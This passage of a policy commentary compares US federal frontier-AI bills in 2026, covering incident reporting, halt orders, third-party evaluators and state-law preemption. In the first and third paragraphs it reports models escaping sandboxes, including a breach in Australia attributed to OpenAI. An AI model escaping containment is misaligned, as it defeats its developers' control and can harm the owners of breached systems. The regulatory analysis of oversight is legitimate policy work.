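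The bill's incident rule is clearly better than California's because it counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads this as covering any escape from a sandbox, but recommends defining "loss of control" so that companies cannot dispute it. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Australian breach to the Commerce Department by August 15. But the bill's incident rules do not require a developer to tell the owner of the breached computer.

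The commentary mainly criticizes the bill for giving the office that receives these reports no power to demand documents or testimony. In aviation, one body collects confidential reports and another uses legal powers to investigate crashes. The bill would create only the first kind of body. It also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which is the wrong direction if dangerous models need less compute each year.

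The bill would give the Commerce Department a new power to order a halt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a chance to appeal. But the department could act only against an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. None of the known escapes of 2026 came near that level. Officials who read a worrying notice in July would rarely have the evidence to stop a run in September, because the model would not yet exist.

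Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the government information more continuously. Under its proposal, federal examiners would work like the Federal Reserve staff who supervise the largest banks, and each company would have to state in its published framework when it will notify federal authorities. Those occasions could include the start of a training run if the regulator insisted. The public would see the frameworks, the test results at release and a yearly summary of the confidential reports on automated research. This division is reasonable for technical details, but a yearly summary is too late and too general to serve as prior notice.

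Anthropic's spokesperson said its draft AI bill would require developers to test their most powerful models and "be transparent to the public about their findings", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment does not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose a lenient one, but credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

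The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed it in that form, the San Francisco plaintiffs would probably have had no court in which to seek most of what they want. There is a case for deciding such questions nationally, since one county judge's order would affect users everywhere. But the draft would remove the state remedy without giving the public prior notice or a vote in exchange. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

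The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in one that Democrats control.
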